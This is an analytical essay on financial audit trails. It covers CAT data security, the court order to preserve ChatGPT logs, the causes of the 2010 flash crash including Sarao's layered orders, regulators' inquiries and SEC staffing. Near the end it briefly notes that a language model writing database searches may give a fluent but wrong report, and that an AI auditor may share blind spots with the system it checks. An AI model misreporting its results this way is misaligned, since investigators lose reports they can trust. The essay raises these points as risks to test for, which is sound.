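The ASA's president, Chris Iacovella, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", according to Randall. Taking out names and tax numbers removed what an identity thief would want, but it did much less to protect trading firms, whose orders can reveal their plans and methods. A fund that wants to buy 2 million shares may spread the purchase over ten days. A thief who saw the first three days' orders could guess the rest, buy ahead of the fund and sell to it at a higher price. Someone with several months of a firm's orders might work out the rules its programs follow. No broker can see its competitors' orders in this detail, and the firms' strongest argument is that the government created a risk that did not exist when each broker held only its own records.

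The SEC's security record gives these critics some support. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file their financial reports, and read results before they were published. The SEC disclosed the intrusion in September 2017, and in January 2019 it charged nine defendants, saying that traders had made at least $4.1 million from the stolen reports. In July 2026 news outlets reported a leak of SEC case files. Randall writes that the leak intensified calls to remove retail investors' identifiers from the CAT. By then the exchanges and FINRA already had permission to delete names, so customer IDs were the main identifiers left to remove.

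Neither incident involved the CAT, but both are relevant to the November proposal, which would put the SEC in charge of the CAT's security. The SEC can answer that it already has access to all the data, so its own weaknesses matter whoever owns the system.

Copies of CAT data are a further risk. SIFMA objects to regulators downloading the data in bulk to their own computers, where the central system's protections no longer apply. In April 2026 the self-regulatory organisations belonged to ten separate groups, so with the SEC there were eleven possible holders. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹¹).

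SIFMA wants regulators to analyse the data inside a secure workspace instead. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* (2020) would have required such workspaces to tighten security, but the SEC never adopted it. Workspaces are less convenient for regulators who already have their own tools, and exchanges worry about the cost of moving their surveillance into them. A breach of a workspace would also expose more than a breach of one exchange's copy. However, a workspace lets one team monitor every search and notice if an analyst looks up a neighbour.

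The existing plan requires encryption and controls on who can log in. The cheapest further protection is to store less data, which both cost-cutters and privacy groups want. Deleting quotes from the CAT protects them from theft but also prevents investigators from reading them.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The same conflict arose over an AI system in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles. Some of the evidence would be in users' conversations. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, and the publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the evidence.

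On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered the free service, most individual subscriptions and many business customers, but not those on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI objected that it had promised users it would delete the logs and that privacy laws in some countries required it to. A district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

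The publishers' argument was strong, because nobody can recover a deleted log if a court later decides that it mattered. The users' argument was also strong. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, almost none of them were involved in the lawsuit, and some had told it about their health or marriages on the understanding that they could delete the conversation. One user tried to intervene in the case, but the court refused.

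OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, although it had to keep those it had already saved. The two sides then disputed how much OpenAI should disclose. In November Wang ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

A sample of 20 million conversations works well for estimating how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' work. If it did so in one conversation in 10,000, the sample would contain about 2,000 examples. Removing names does not affect the count, but what a user wrote can still identify them. An anonymized sample would not help a user who claimed that ChatGPT had given them dangerous advice on a particular night. That conversation would probably not be in the sample, and if it were, it would be hard to tell whose it was.

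## Working out causes from the records

Investigators who have complete and trustworthy records still have to find out what caused the event. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the time window, and open it well before the earliest suspected cause. On 6 May 2010, a window that opened at 2:32 p.m., when the sale that regulators later blamed began, would have cut out more than two hours of deceptive orders from Navinder Sarao.
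2. Collect the records for that window, including orders that never traded, and for a few ordinary days to compare it with.
3. Remove duplicates, so that one order does not count as several.
4. Put all times on one clock. Time zones can mislead as badly as drift. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official report with 2:32 p.m. marked as Chicago time, an hour out, although their own calculations use the correct time.
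5. Link the records of each order, and link the accounts that one person controls.
6. Rebuild the state of the market at each moment. If the rebuilt order book would have produced different trades from those that took place, some records are missing or wrong.
7. List the rival explanations and write down what each predicts. According to Compliance Week, SEC and CFTC staff had six main working hypotheses and findings 12 days after the flash crash.
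8. Test the predictions, starting with those on which two explanations disagree.

In practice, investigators go back and forth between steps because linking records often exposes duplicates. They can also reconstruct the sequence of events correctly and still disagree about the cause, as happened after the flash crash. All times below are in New York time.

### A program to sell 75,000 contracts

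The final official report, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length, began by describing a nervous market in which buyers were already scarce. A mutual fund company sold the 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk of shares it owned. Each minute from 2:32 p.m., its program tried to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The report did not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that news outlets had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed.

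A volume target can create a feedback loop, as Marron (2010) explains in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*. Suppose a program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, it sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth and volume rises to 60,000, it sells 5,400, although no new buyers have arrived. Fast traders did something like this on 6 May. In about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, 49 per cent of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

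By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Other traders bought some of them and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then recovered.

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to the report on 1 October 2010, the day the SEC announced it. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. During the steepest three and a half minutes the program made less than 5 per cent of sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. Waddell & Reed had defended itself similarly in May, saying the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily.

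CME Group's figures fit the official ones, since a program that had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45 still had 40,000 left to sell during the recovery. By CME's figures, the program also fell well short of its target of 9 per cent of volume in the minutes when prices fell fastest, so the feedback was weaker than the design suggests. But share of volume is a poor measure of the program's effect. When two fast traders sell the same contract to each other ten times, volume rises by ten and the program's share shrinks, yet someone still has to hold the contracts that the program sold.

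### Following 15,000 accounts

Kirilenko and colleagues, economists who had all worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, studied who ended up holding the E-Mini contracts. They had a record of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, which identified the buying and selling accounts by code and showed which side had accepted the other's price. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading behavior.

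| Class | How they assigned it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day and kept small positions | Never held more than about 4,000 contracts |
| Market makers | Other accounts that did the same, about 190 a day | Never held more than about 1,500 |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | Ended the day with a position of at least 15 per cent of their volume | Sellers outsold buyers by 33,944 contracts during the fall |
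| Opportunistic traders | The rest | Absorbed most of that difference |
| Small traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts that day | Under 1 per cent of volume |

They assigned accounts to the first two classes using only data from 3 to 5 May. If they had included 6 May, a fast trader that dumped its contracts or built up an unusual position that day might have dropped out of its class because of the crash, and the class would have looked calmer than it was.

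For each second, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the change in each group's holdings with the change in price in that second and the 20 before it. This relationship did not change significantly for high-frequency traders while the price fell, but it did for market makers. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

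High-frequency traders could have contributed to the crash even if their trading pattern did not change. A program that always sells just after a price drop may do little harm on a quiet day but a great deal when buyers are scarce. An earlier version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The final version makes no causal claim from the second-by-second comparison, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other.

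### Sarao's orders

Kirilenko and colleagues' data did not include orders that failed to trade, and prosecutors later charged Sarao, who traded from his home in Britain, over such orders. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015), he asked a software company in June 2009 for a "cancel if close" function. The resulting program placed four to six large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so that almost none traded. This form of order layering was designed to look like heavy selling. While the program ran, Sarao sold contracts and bought them back slightly cheaper, and after switching it off he bought contracts and resold them at a slightly higher price.

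On 6 May 2010, Navinder Sarao ran his trading program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. It kept sell orders for 3,000 contracts in the order book, rising to 3,600 at 2:13, which made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders. By the end, his orders nearly equalled all the buy orders in volume. The program replaced or modified its orders more than 19,000 times. Sarao made about $879,000 that day.

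The exchange had these orders, each with a code identifying the trader, and it already knew of Sarao. In March 2010 it had complained to his broker that he had set off 1,613 rejection messages in five minutes. Sarao replied that he had been showing a friend what "the high frequency geeks" did all day. The exchange also wrote to him about some earlier orders in a letter dated 6 May, the day of the flash crash.

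Sarao probably escaped notice in 2010 because SEC and CFTC staff were trying to find out why buyers had left, and his orders were on the selling side. His orders would have looked like everyone else's in a total of all sell orders. In records of trades, he would have looked like a busy day trader who ended each day holding nothing. His program's orders also disappeared shortly before the steepest fall, which began at about 2:41.

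The case against Sarao began when an outsider who had studied the crash reported his conduct, according to the whistle-blower's lawyer, cited in HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco*. An FBI agent swore the criminal complaint in February 2015, and the CFTC sued in April. British police arrested Sarao on 21 April, National Law Review reported. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) accuses him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, only from July 2011, so its claims about the crash on 6 May 2010 rest on the older offence of manipulation. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and no trial tested how much he had contributed to the crash.

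### Would the crash have happened without the order?

The figures already given allow a rough estimate of the large sale's effect. During the fall, fundamental sellers outsold fundamental buyers by 33,944 contracts, and the program sold about 35,000. Without the program, that excess would have disappeared if everyone else had traded the same way. But others would have changed their trades, and this affects every method of estimating the sale's effect.

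The most direct way to measure an order's effect is to replay the order book without it, matching all the other orders again. Suppose a book holds buy orders for 300 shares at $20.00, 1,000 at $19.90 and 2,000 at $19.50. Firm A sells 800 shares, which takes the price to $19.90. Firm B's program is set to sell 1,000 shares if the price touches $19.90, and its sale takes the price to $19.50. A replay without A's order still includes B's, and the price falls to $19.90, so this method attributes 40 cents of the 50-cent fall to A. But without A's order, B would not have sold and the price would have stayed at $20.00.

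The error can also go the other way. A replay keeps buyers who came only for the low price, which makes A's sale look more harmful than it was. The method is useless for Sarao's layered orders, because the accusation is that other traders reacted to seeing them. None of the orders traded on 6 May, so deleting them leaves every trade unchanged and the replay shows no effect.

In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) used E-Mini order book data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 to test whether an excess of sell orders predicted the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts placed where Sarao usually placed his was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one per cent). Just before the trading pause, the price fell by about 500 basis points.

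That comparison is between a five-second effect and a fall that lasted minutes, but Sarao's orders were in the book for 143 minutes. If the effect had recurred every five seconds and grown in proportion to the size of his orders, it would have totaled about 30 basis points, while the price fell 361 basis points over the 143 minutes. On this rough calculation, his orders could account for about a twelfth of the afternoon's slide, and for the final plunge only if the slide had helped to drive buyers away.

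The estimate is an average over mostly calmer days, and prices may react more strongly when traders are frightened. The effect was statistically significant only when Aldrich and colleagues included 6 May. They suspect that Sarao's program just happened to be active on a day when prices fell for other reasons. The prosecution's expert found that prices typically fell while the program ran and rebounded when it stopped. Sarao may have chosen to run it when prices were already falling, although that would explain the falls better than the rebounds.

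Comparison with similar days also suggests that Sarao's orders were not enough on their own to cause the crash. He ran the program for 265 minutes on 6 May, the day of the crash, but the market did not crash when he ran it for 212 minutes on 27 April, 200 on 4 May and 254 on 5 May. The large sale can't be checked this way because it was the biggest one-day change in any trader's E-Mini position that year.

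Another method is to simulate the traders. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulated market with two fast traders and one ordinary trader. The fast traders sell when the price has just dropped by two steps and buy when it has just risen by two, while the ordinary trader acts at random. They ran the simulation 100 times at each of 12 settings and counted a move of 5 per cent within about a minute as a crash. They then added a large seller by raising both the chance that an ordinary trade was a sale and the chance that a new order was an offer to sell from 50 to 54 per cent.

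| Chance that the ordinary trader acts next | Crashes without the seller | Crashes with the seller | Share of crashes due to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 | All |
| 70% | 11 | 22 | 50% |
| 60% | 45 | 54 | 17% |
| 30% | 70 | 81 | 14% |
| 5% | 87 | 95 | 8% |

At the 60 per cent setting, 45 of the 54 crashes would presumably have happened anyway, so the seller made the difference in about one in six. The last column, calculated from their results, shows that this share depends on how many ordinary traders remained, which was changing on 6 May.

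With 100 runs, a difference between 45 and 54 could be due to chance. But the seller raised the number of crashes at 11 of the 12 settings, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing. Its size is not convincing, because the simulated market crashes far more often than real ones do and its fast traders follow a rule that Aldrich and colleagues describe as stylised. Unlike a replay, a simulation can include reactions, but only those its designers wrote.

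### Missing records and different questions

The regulators and CME Group agreed on the main figures, so better records would not have ended their dispute. CME Group argued that the sale was legitimate and ordinary in size. The regulators' staff wanted to know what had set off the fall, and a legitimate sale can set one off in a weak market.

Much of the disagreement over Sarao's role in the 2010 Flash Crash is also about which causal question to ask. The complaints say that he "contributed to" an imbalance, which could be true even if the crash would have happened without him. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that he was a necessary cause, and add that even if he was, nobody could have foreseen the result. Whether he could have foreseen it matters to someone deciding his punishment, but not to an exchange trying to prevent another crash.

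Missing records account for other disagreements. The study of 15,000 accounts could not have tested the case against Sarao without records of the orders that never traded. Prosecutors' consultants had those records, but an order book does not show whether another firm's program reacted to the orders. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can now rule out the possibility that programs were watching for sell orders deep in the book and that ordinary traders left as a result. Records of the prices each program received and the rule it applied could have settled the question.

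The cause of the recovery is uncertain for a similar reason. Regulators credited the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues found that from 2:42:45 some off-exchange trades in the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the public price feed late, without being labelled as late. The feed jumped between old and current prices, which may have caused programs to withdraw from the market. After the pause, prices kept falling for about 15 seconds, then began to rise when the late reports briefly stopped. The reports began to carry a label at 2:46:18, when the delay had reached 90 seconds. The late reports may have been a cause of the crash or a symptom of heavy trading. To find out, investigators would need to know which price feeds each program was using.

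## Whether regulators can analyse the records they receive

The Chicago exchange had records of Navinder Sarao's orders in 2010, but his case began only when an outsider who had studied that year's flash crash reported him. Searching such records for the right pattern takes computers, legal access to every market involved, and staff who understand both the trading and the data.

### From a question to an answer

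The CAT received about 611 billion events on an average day in 2024. A computer that reads 10 million events a second would need 17 hours to read them all. Engineers can spread the data over a thousand machines and cut the time to about a minute. They can also file the data by date and security. If one stock accounts for one in 10,000 of the day's events, a single machine can read all 61 million of them in six seconds. But an investigator who wants to know whether anyone layered orders in any stock still has to search the whole day's events.

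Even with fast search tools, analysts need to know what to look for. An analyst who looks for layering by counting only cancelled orders could miss much of what Sarao's program did, because it often changed an order's price instead of cancelling it. An analyst who knew how traders move orders around would count both cancellations and price changes, and would also know which market makers change thousands of prices a day for ordinary reasons.

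### Four inquiries

Better records ought to shorten an inquiry, but the public reports on four US market events don't show a clear trend.

| Event | Time to public report | Main records available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 5 months | Futures order book, and order books from four stock exchanges | Blamed a large sale in a weak market |
| Treasury market, 15 October 2014 | 9 months | Order books from the main electronic platforms and the futures exchange | No single cause |
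| Stock market opening, 24 August 2015 | 4 months | Exchanges' data feeds | Data, with no conclusion about the cause |
| GameStop, January 2021 | 9 months | Exchanges' feeds, older audit trails and an unfinished CAT | Account of events and topics for further study |

In October 2014, the yield on the US government's ten-year Treasury note, which falls when the note's price rises, dropped from 2.02 to 1.86 per cent in just over six minutes and returned to 1.99 per cent in the next five. No news explained the move. Staff from the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC investigated it and published the *Joint Staff Report* (2015).

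Regulators studying the swing in Treasury prices had records of orders and trades from the two main electronic platforms for Treasury securities and from the futures exchange, with codes identifying the participants. They had the same data for 16 other days, four of them volatile. These records were enough to rebuild the order books at least to the millisecond. Waiting orders for the ten-year note had fallen to about 20 per cent of their usual level. For a time, banks offered few or no Treasury securities for sale, while fast trading firms kept quoting but in smaller amounts. No large trade or order appeared to have directly caused the swing.

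The work was slow partly because the data were hard to access. The blog Washington Outside (2015) reported that Jay Powell, then a Federal Reserve governor, said he was very surprised at how difficult the data had been. The CFTC routinely received an audit trail for Treasury futures, but officials had little information on trades in the securities themselves. The blog also reported that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had opposed an audit trail for that market in 1992. According to Finadium, FINRA's members began reporting their Treasury trades on 10 July 2017, almost three years after the event.

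The staff also had to match firms across the futures and securities markets and sort them into types, which took judgment because some banks traded like fast trading firms. Market participants suggested that dealers had sold options that would lose them money if prices swung, and had bought Treasuries to limit their losses as the swing began. The staff could not test this because they had no data on interest-rate options.

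By August 2015 the SEC had a tool called MIDAS, which collects the public price feeds for shares and the more detailed feeds that individual exchanges sell. On 24 August the Dow Jones index fell about 7 per cent at the open, after a steep overnight fall in China. SEC staff published a research note on the fall on 29 December, according to Katten. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* criticised the note for giving no reason for the slide. A month later, an SEC lawyer told traders that the 88-page note was meant to put the data out first, so that staff could then "sift through the data to find the meat", Markets Media reported.

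Some of the analysis did produce an answer. In March 2016 the SEC published a staff paper by Gerig and Murphy, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, on why trading in many exchange-traded funds had automatically paused that morning. They found that trading had surged as buyers and sellers willing to quote withdrew. Funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, and heavily traded funds were less likely to. This question was easier than why the whole market fell, because Gerig and Murphy could compare funds that paused with funds that did not, while the market's fall was a single event with nothing to compare it with.

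GameStop, a video-game retailer, became the best known of the "meme stocks" when small investors bought its shares heavily in January 2021. The SEC (2021) published its staff's report on the episode on 18 October. The law firm Goodwin (2021) dismissed the report as little more than a second-hand retelling and a beginner's guide to how the market works. Two commissioners were also critical of it, but their *Statement by Commissioners Peirce and Roisman on Staff Report* (2021) thanked the staff for keeping the Commission "fully and timely informed" during the volatility. The staff evidently knew a good deal in January, so they probably did not spend most of the nine months before publication finding out what had happened.

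The date of a public report is therefore a poor measure of how fast regulators can analyse data, because the time before publication also includes drafting, negotiation between agencies and policy decisions. A more useful figure would be the number of days staff took to give their superiors a first account that later proved correct. Regulators could publish that figure without revealing anyone's trades. The four events are also a small and varied sample. The 2014 inquiry covered several regulators' territory, while the 2015 note had a narrower scope.

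Better data let staff answer different questions. In 2010 they had struggled to assemble the order books at all, but by 2015 they could study individual funds' pauses. The data still did not show why people traded. The Treasury inquiry found that ten firms did more than 90 per cent of all fast trading firms' trading in the securities, but to learn why those ten had cut back their orders, someone would have had to ask them or read their programs' logs.

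### What the CAT added

MIDAS can show how many shares were on offer at each price at 9:31 a.m., and the SEC's *Market Structure* page offers statistics from it down to a millionth of a second. MIDAS cannot follow an order from a customer through a broker to an exchange. To do that, SEC staff used to request data from the older audit trails, which the exchanges and FINRA owned. Staff also had daily clearing house reports of each firm's trading volume in a stock or its positions in options, which they used mostly to decide whom to contact.

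With the CAT, staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges can search linked orders themselves. The system must support at least 3,000 users at once, according to InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC*, though actual use may be much lower. Requests through one of the search tools averaged about 165 per trading day from January to November 2025 across the SEC and ten groups of self-regulatory organisations, not counting bulk downloads. The cost savings that the SEC allowed in September 2025 included dropping some functions of the online search tools, which made the data a little harder to use.

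Investigators use the CAT to look for spoofing and layering, which blue sheets can't show. It also helped in a case of front-running, which is trading ahead of another person's large order. In December 2022 the SEC charged Billimek, a financial professional, and an associate, Williams, over a $47 million scheme to trade ahead of Billimek's employer. *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* (Schiffrin, 2025) quotes the SEC's statement that its staff used the database to uncover Williams's trading and identify how he profited.

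This kind of search suits front-running because an unrelated trader might buy a stock minutes before a fund's large purchase once or twice, but doing so repeatedly is hard to explain as coincidence. An investigator needs the times of both sets of orders to see the pattern, and the old blue sheets lacked them. The SEC's statement that the CAT uncovered the scheme is good evidence, though it cannot show how long the scheme would have lasted without the CAT.

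The ASA, the trade group that sued over the CAT's funding, argues that regulators could do such work without a customer ID. Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support* reports its view that order data with each broker's own account codes would be enough, because brokers can answer targeted questions quickly. This would work for a suspect who uses one account, since the whole pattern would appear under one code. If the suspect spread the trades over five brokers, each account might show too few coincidences to attract attention, and the investigator would not know which brokers to ask.

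Regulators see even the raw orders in the CAT only after the trading day has ended, although Schiffrin also cites scholars who describe it as a real-time feed. Regulators therefore use the CAT to review past trading, and the exchanges' own systems have to detect problems as they happen.

The SEC has had trouble supervising its own users of CAT data. Its inspector general completed an audit entitled *Additional Oversight and Monitoring of the SEC's CAT Usage Is Needed* between October 2024 and March 2025, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). Gillison, writing for Reuters, reported that the auditors found an "elevated" risk of a data leak and that the SEC had not regularly checked whether users followed the rules for protecting the data, though it had recently taken steps to fix this. Exchange and FINRA staff must sign an affidavit promising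 to use the data only for regulatory work, according to CAT NMS Plan's *Who has access to CAT Data and how is it used?* An audit trail of searches is the natural way to check that users keep this promise.

### Fewer people at the SEC

In March 2025 the SEC had the equivalent of 4,732 full-time employees. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2025), in *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges*, found that 13 per cent of staff had taken resignation or retirement offers early that year, and up to 26 per cent in some smaller offices. Over the fiscal year, 17.8 per cent left, more than five times the previous year's rate. The number of contract workers fell by about 27 per cent, and a hiring freeze made it hard to replace those who left.

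SEC officials told the inspector general that the agency could still do its oversight work, but that the effects of missing skills might not show up immediately. That is plausible for data analysis. If five people understand how the order data fit together and each has a 17.8 per cent chance of leaving in a year, the chance that at least one leaves is about 62 per cent (1 − 0.822⁵). Routine searches would continue without that person, and the loss might become obvious only on the day of a crash, when someone needs an unusual question answered within hours.

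Even before the cuts, some staff who worked on new rules between 2018 and 2022 had told auditors they were short of data and time for economic analysis. The inspector general planned to review the SEC's market surveillance in the 2026 fiscal year.

One proposal is for the SEC to run the CAT itself. The CAT's 2026 budget of $156 million would add more than a third to the roughly $407 million the SEC committed to information technology contracts in the 2025 fiscal year, and the agency had just cancelled about $38 million of such contracts. FINRA CAT could continue the technical work under contract, but SEC staff would have to assess its bills, security and requests for changes. The SEC's inspector general named contract management and data protection among the agency's four main challenges.

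The inspector general also rated the SEC's ability to detect security problems lowest of the five functions it assessed for 2024. In a separate review, it found that an automated policy that staff poorly understood had wiped the phone of the former chair, Gary Gensler, and destroyed federal records. The SEC, which enforces record-keeping rules on firms, had not backed up these records. The amount of data was tiny compared with the CAT, but the cause was similar to the failures at Knight Capital and J.P. Morgan, which also lost control of automated systems because nobody had checked the settings.

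Public funding could also expose the CAT to government shutdowns. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) notes that a 43-day shutdown limited the office's auditors' access to SEC staff and information. The CAT currently runs on fees from exchanges and brokers, so a shutdown does not cut off its money. If Congress funded it instead, a lapse in funding could interrupt the system unless the SEC had paid its contractor in advance or the law made an exception.

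In August 2026 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the agency would evaluate whether it had the resources to take over the CAT's oversight (Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The evaluation would have to include the cost of analysts as well as storage. It would also have to account for work with the CFTC, because the CAT leaves out futures and staff at both agencies would have to work together on any crash that involved both futures and securities.

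### Many small teams in Europe

In the EU, each national regulator needs people who can read order data. Citigroup's sales in May 2022 involved exchanges in 13 countries. If each regulator kept three specialists who could rebuild an order book, that would be 39 people, many of whom would rarely use the skill. A shared team could be smaller and more practised. MiFID II's common format for order records makes sharing easier, since a program written for one venue's data should work on another's.

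Authorities that read logs under the EU AI Act will not have a common log format, at least until the technical standards arrive. Suppose a national authority investigates hiring software from ten vendors, each with its own log format, and an analyst needs two weeks to understand each format. The analyst would spend 20 weeks on this before comparing the products. The authority would also need staff who could run an old version of a model and check whether a small change in an application altered the score.

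Article 70 of the Act requires each country to give its authorities enough money and permanent staff, including people with a deep understanding of AI and data. Some countries missed the August 2025 deadline for choosing those authorities, which leaves the late ones less time to hire before the first logging duties begin in December 2027.

### Using software to search the trail

Regulators already depend on software for routine checks, such as those FINRA ran on its older audit trail. Newer AI tools could also turn an investigator's question into a database search, or learn from past cases what manipulation looks like. The SEC set up an AI Task Force in 2025 and appointed a chief AI officer, who surveyed how its divisions used AI. The inspector general warned that budgets and AI expertise were uncertain across the federal government, and noted that many AI vendors were new to federal security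 requirements.

Because manipulation is rare, even an accurate detection program can produce more false alerts than investigators can check. Suppose a program examines a million accounts a day, 100 of which are being used to layer orders. It catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000 accounts. Fewer than one alert in 100 is correct, and at an hour each, investigators would need about 10,000 hours to check one day's alerts. If the false alarm rate were 0.01 per cent, there would be about 100 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be correct. Catching 95 of the layering accounts instead of 90 would make far less difference.

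A language model that writes searches can also answer a slightly different question from the one asked. If an investigator asks whether a firm layered orders on 3 March, the model might count only cancellations, find few, and report no evidence of layering. The answer would be fluent, so a hurried investigator might not notice the mistake. The remedy is to save the search, the data the search returned and the model's version, so that another analyst can read the search and run it again.

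Automated tools have done poorly on harder tasks. Even the best method that researchers tried on the logs of failed AI agents usually missed the decisive mistake. Later models may well do better, but a regulator should test any tool on the kind of records it receives before relying on it. One way is to add invented examples of manipulation to a copy of real order data and count how many the tool finds. Someone other than the tool's builders should invent the examples, since the builders would tend to include only tricks they had already thought of.

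An AI system that audits another may share its blind spots if both come from the same developer or learned from similar data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. A company under investigation could also try to shape its logs to pass the regulator's checks. Having people review randomly selected cases helps with both problems, because neither system chooses the cases.

### Data first or analysts first

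Some sceptics of a bigger audit trail argue that regulators lack the capacity to analyse the records they already have. Sarao's case supports this argument, as does the Treasury inquiry, whose staff had millisecond records of the main markets and still found no single cause. Citigroup's monitoring staff also had the alerts they needed in 2022 and did not act on them in time. On this view, every extra field adds cost and more data that an overworked team will ignore.

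The opposing argument is that people learn to analyse data by having access to it. SEC staff published a series of studies of market structure once they had MIDAS, and Federal Reserve staff wrote about Treasury trades after brokers began to report them. The Treasury inquiry also supports this argument, because missing options data left a plausible explanation untested, and more analysts would not have solved that problem.

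For a known offence such as front-running across several brokers, the evidence favours getting the data first, because no analyst could have seen the pattern in the old records. For sudden crashes, the CAT already provides most of the order data, and regulators mainly lack experienced staff and the firms' own records of why their programs acted. More order data would help little with crashes, unless it came from markets the CAT leaves out.

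Hiring specialists to analyse the records would cost little compared with the database. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, 5 per cent of the CAT's 2026 budget would pay for 26 of them. At present, savings on storage cannot pay for SEC staff, because brokers and exchanges pay for the CAT while Congress sets the SEC's budget. If Congress funded both, the SEC could move money from storage to analysts, but in a tight year it could also dismiss analysts to keep the database running.
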